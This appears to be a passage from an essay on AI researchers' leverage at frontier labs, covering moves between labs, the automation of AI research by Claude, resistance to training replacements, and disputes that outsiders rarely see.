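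In Hirschman's basic account, people who leave give something up and get away from the problem. The most sought-after AI researchers can move to another lab without giving up much, but they can't get away from the risks of AI.

Axios describes labs struggling to keep top researchers despite offering enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. Google lost John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, to OpenAI in the same month. Researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A competitor can therefore recruit someone without offering more money. Curi adds that the most elite researchers get favorable vesting schedules, which presumably means they forfeit less equity when they leave.

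Changing jobs is still risky or difficult for some people. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from job candidates. Suits like this could make employers and candidates more cautious. The labs also compete hardest for a small group of stars, so less famous employees may find it much harder to leave.

Hirschman's theory of exit and voice can accommodate easy exit, since the difficulty of leaving can vary, but it has more trouble with where people go. A shipper who switched from the Nigerian railways to trucks had no reason to worry about making the trucking company too powerful. An AI researcher who joins another lab strengthens it, and she may believe that the leading lab will determine how safe AI is.

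In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if one lab led and 20% if the other did. If a researcher's move to the safer lab raises its chance of leading by one percentage point, the total risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. If she is wrong about which lab is safer, her move raises the risk by the same amount. She may also speed up AI development in general, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

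People can also send a message by changing jobs, as when Anthropic's new recruits explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may mention a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead the other companies about what researchers want.

Hirschman's theory needs an amendment for AI researchers who leave a lab to join a competitor. He recognized that an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war. These researchers are more like an official who resigns and then works for another country in the same war. To judge whether such a departure helped, we have to look at what happens at both labs.

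### Researchers who build their own replacements

An employee's threat to leave works only if management needs her. Most theories of expert employees assume that it does, but AI labs are trying to automate much of what their experts do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was doing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

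Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the tasks were. A Claude model may be biased when judging Claude's contribution, but if Anthropic used the same method for both months, that bias alone probably wouldn't produce such a large increase.

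Automation can weaken one researcher's threat to leave and strengthen another's, so researchers haven't necessarily lost 26% of their leverage. Suppose 100 researchers using AI produce what 300 used to produce without it, and then ten resign. If AI can take over their work, the lab loses little output. If they are the people who choose the experiments and check the results, and nobody else can do this, the lab loses what used to be the output of 30 people.

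A professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the whole research process, "the human will become the bottleneck". People in that position have a lot of bargaining power until their employer finds a way to do without them.

So far, the researchers in shortest supply seem to have gained power. Curi concluded in October that some had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in framing the debate over AI safety and regulation.

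*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why workers might gain while AI is still learning from them. In its model, a firm deters slacking by threatening dismissal, but this threat is weaker if doing the job properly also trains the AI that will replace the worker. For example, slackers might lose their jobs at a rate of 50% a year while honest workers normally keep theirs. If honest work trains an AI that replaces the worker at a rate of 30% a year, slacking raises her risk of losing the job by 20 points instead of 50. The job then has to be worth two and a half times as much to her before she will do it properly, so the firm has to pay her more.

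The gain can disappear once the AI has learned the job. Gans and Landry discuss a related model, by Cullen, Li and Li, in which pay falls at that point because the firm has a better alternative to the worker. In Gans and Landry's own model, a large enough bonus for completing the training also removes the gain. Shares in an AI lab may work a little like that bonus, because they should rise in value if automation succeeds. The model is only a rough guide to AI researchers, because they design the systems as well as supplying examples of how to work.

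Employees at Meta showed that people can resist training their replacements. In April 2026 the company began recording their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the program or make it optional, and by June Meta had scaled it back. The company was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, so the threat of layoffs didn't prevent collective action.

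Axios reports that some researchers think their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time. They could use that time to demand safety rules or to earn as much as possible, and choosing money might look like declining concern about safety.

Management still depends on its experts, as the theories assume, but the theories need to account for how that dependence changes over time and differs between jobs. Anthropic could test this with its task categories and personnel records. If automation reduces experts' leverage, managers should become less willing to grant requests or match outside offers for people whose tasks Claude now leads.

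### Disputes that outsiders never see

The evidence for these amendments comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and from people who chose to speak publicly. Suppose the labs have 100 serious disputes in a year, and ten end in resignations and 90 in some kind of agreement. If journalists learn about eight of the resignations and three of the agreements, 73% of the disputes they know about will have ended in resignation, compared with 10% of all disputes.

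Jacob Coxon's dramatic resignation was the kind of case that attracts attention, but Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic. Those who stay, including researchers who got what they wanted in a meeting, have less reason to explain their decision publicly.

Confidentiality also hides serious disagreements. Zarkesh says the data OpenAI published on its models' text prediction are among the most closely guarded information at frontier labs. If OpenAI's staff disagreed about publishing them, they could hardly have explained the disagreement to outsiders before publication. The labs may become even harder to observe. Of the 25 people interviewed by Field and colleagues, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities for their own use.

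People at AI labs may also be more worried than their public statements suggest. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Coxon said that people who spoke cautiously in public had told him privately that they were afraid of what they were building. His account can't show how common this is. But if many employees hide their fears, the public record misses much potential dissent while exaggerating how often disputes end in departures.

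A few documented cases in which someone objected, managers changed the plan and everyone stayed would be better evidence about cohesion than more resignation letters. Some of the commercial sacrifices that Amodei says Anthropic has made may have started with an employee's complaint.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It says the evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. They could also report how often employees' objections changed a decision, without revealing technical secrets, but they would miss objections that employees never raised because they thought it pointless.
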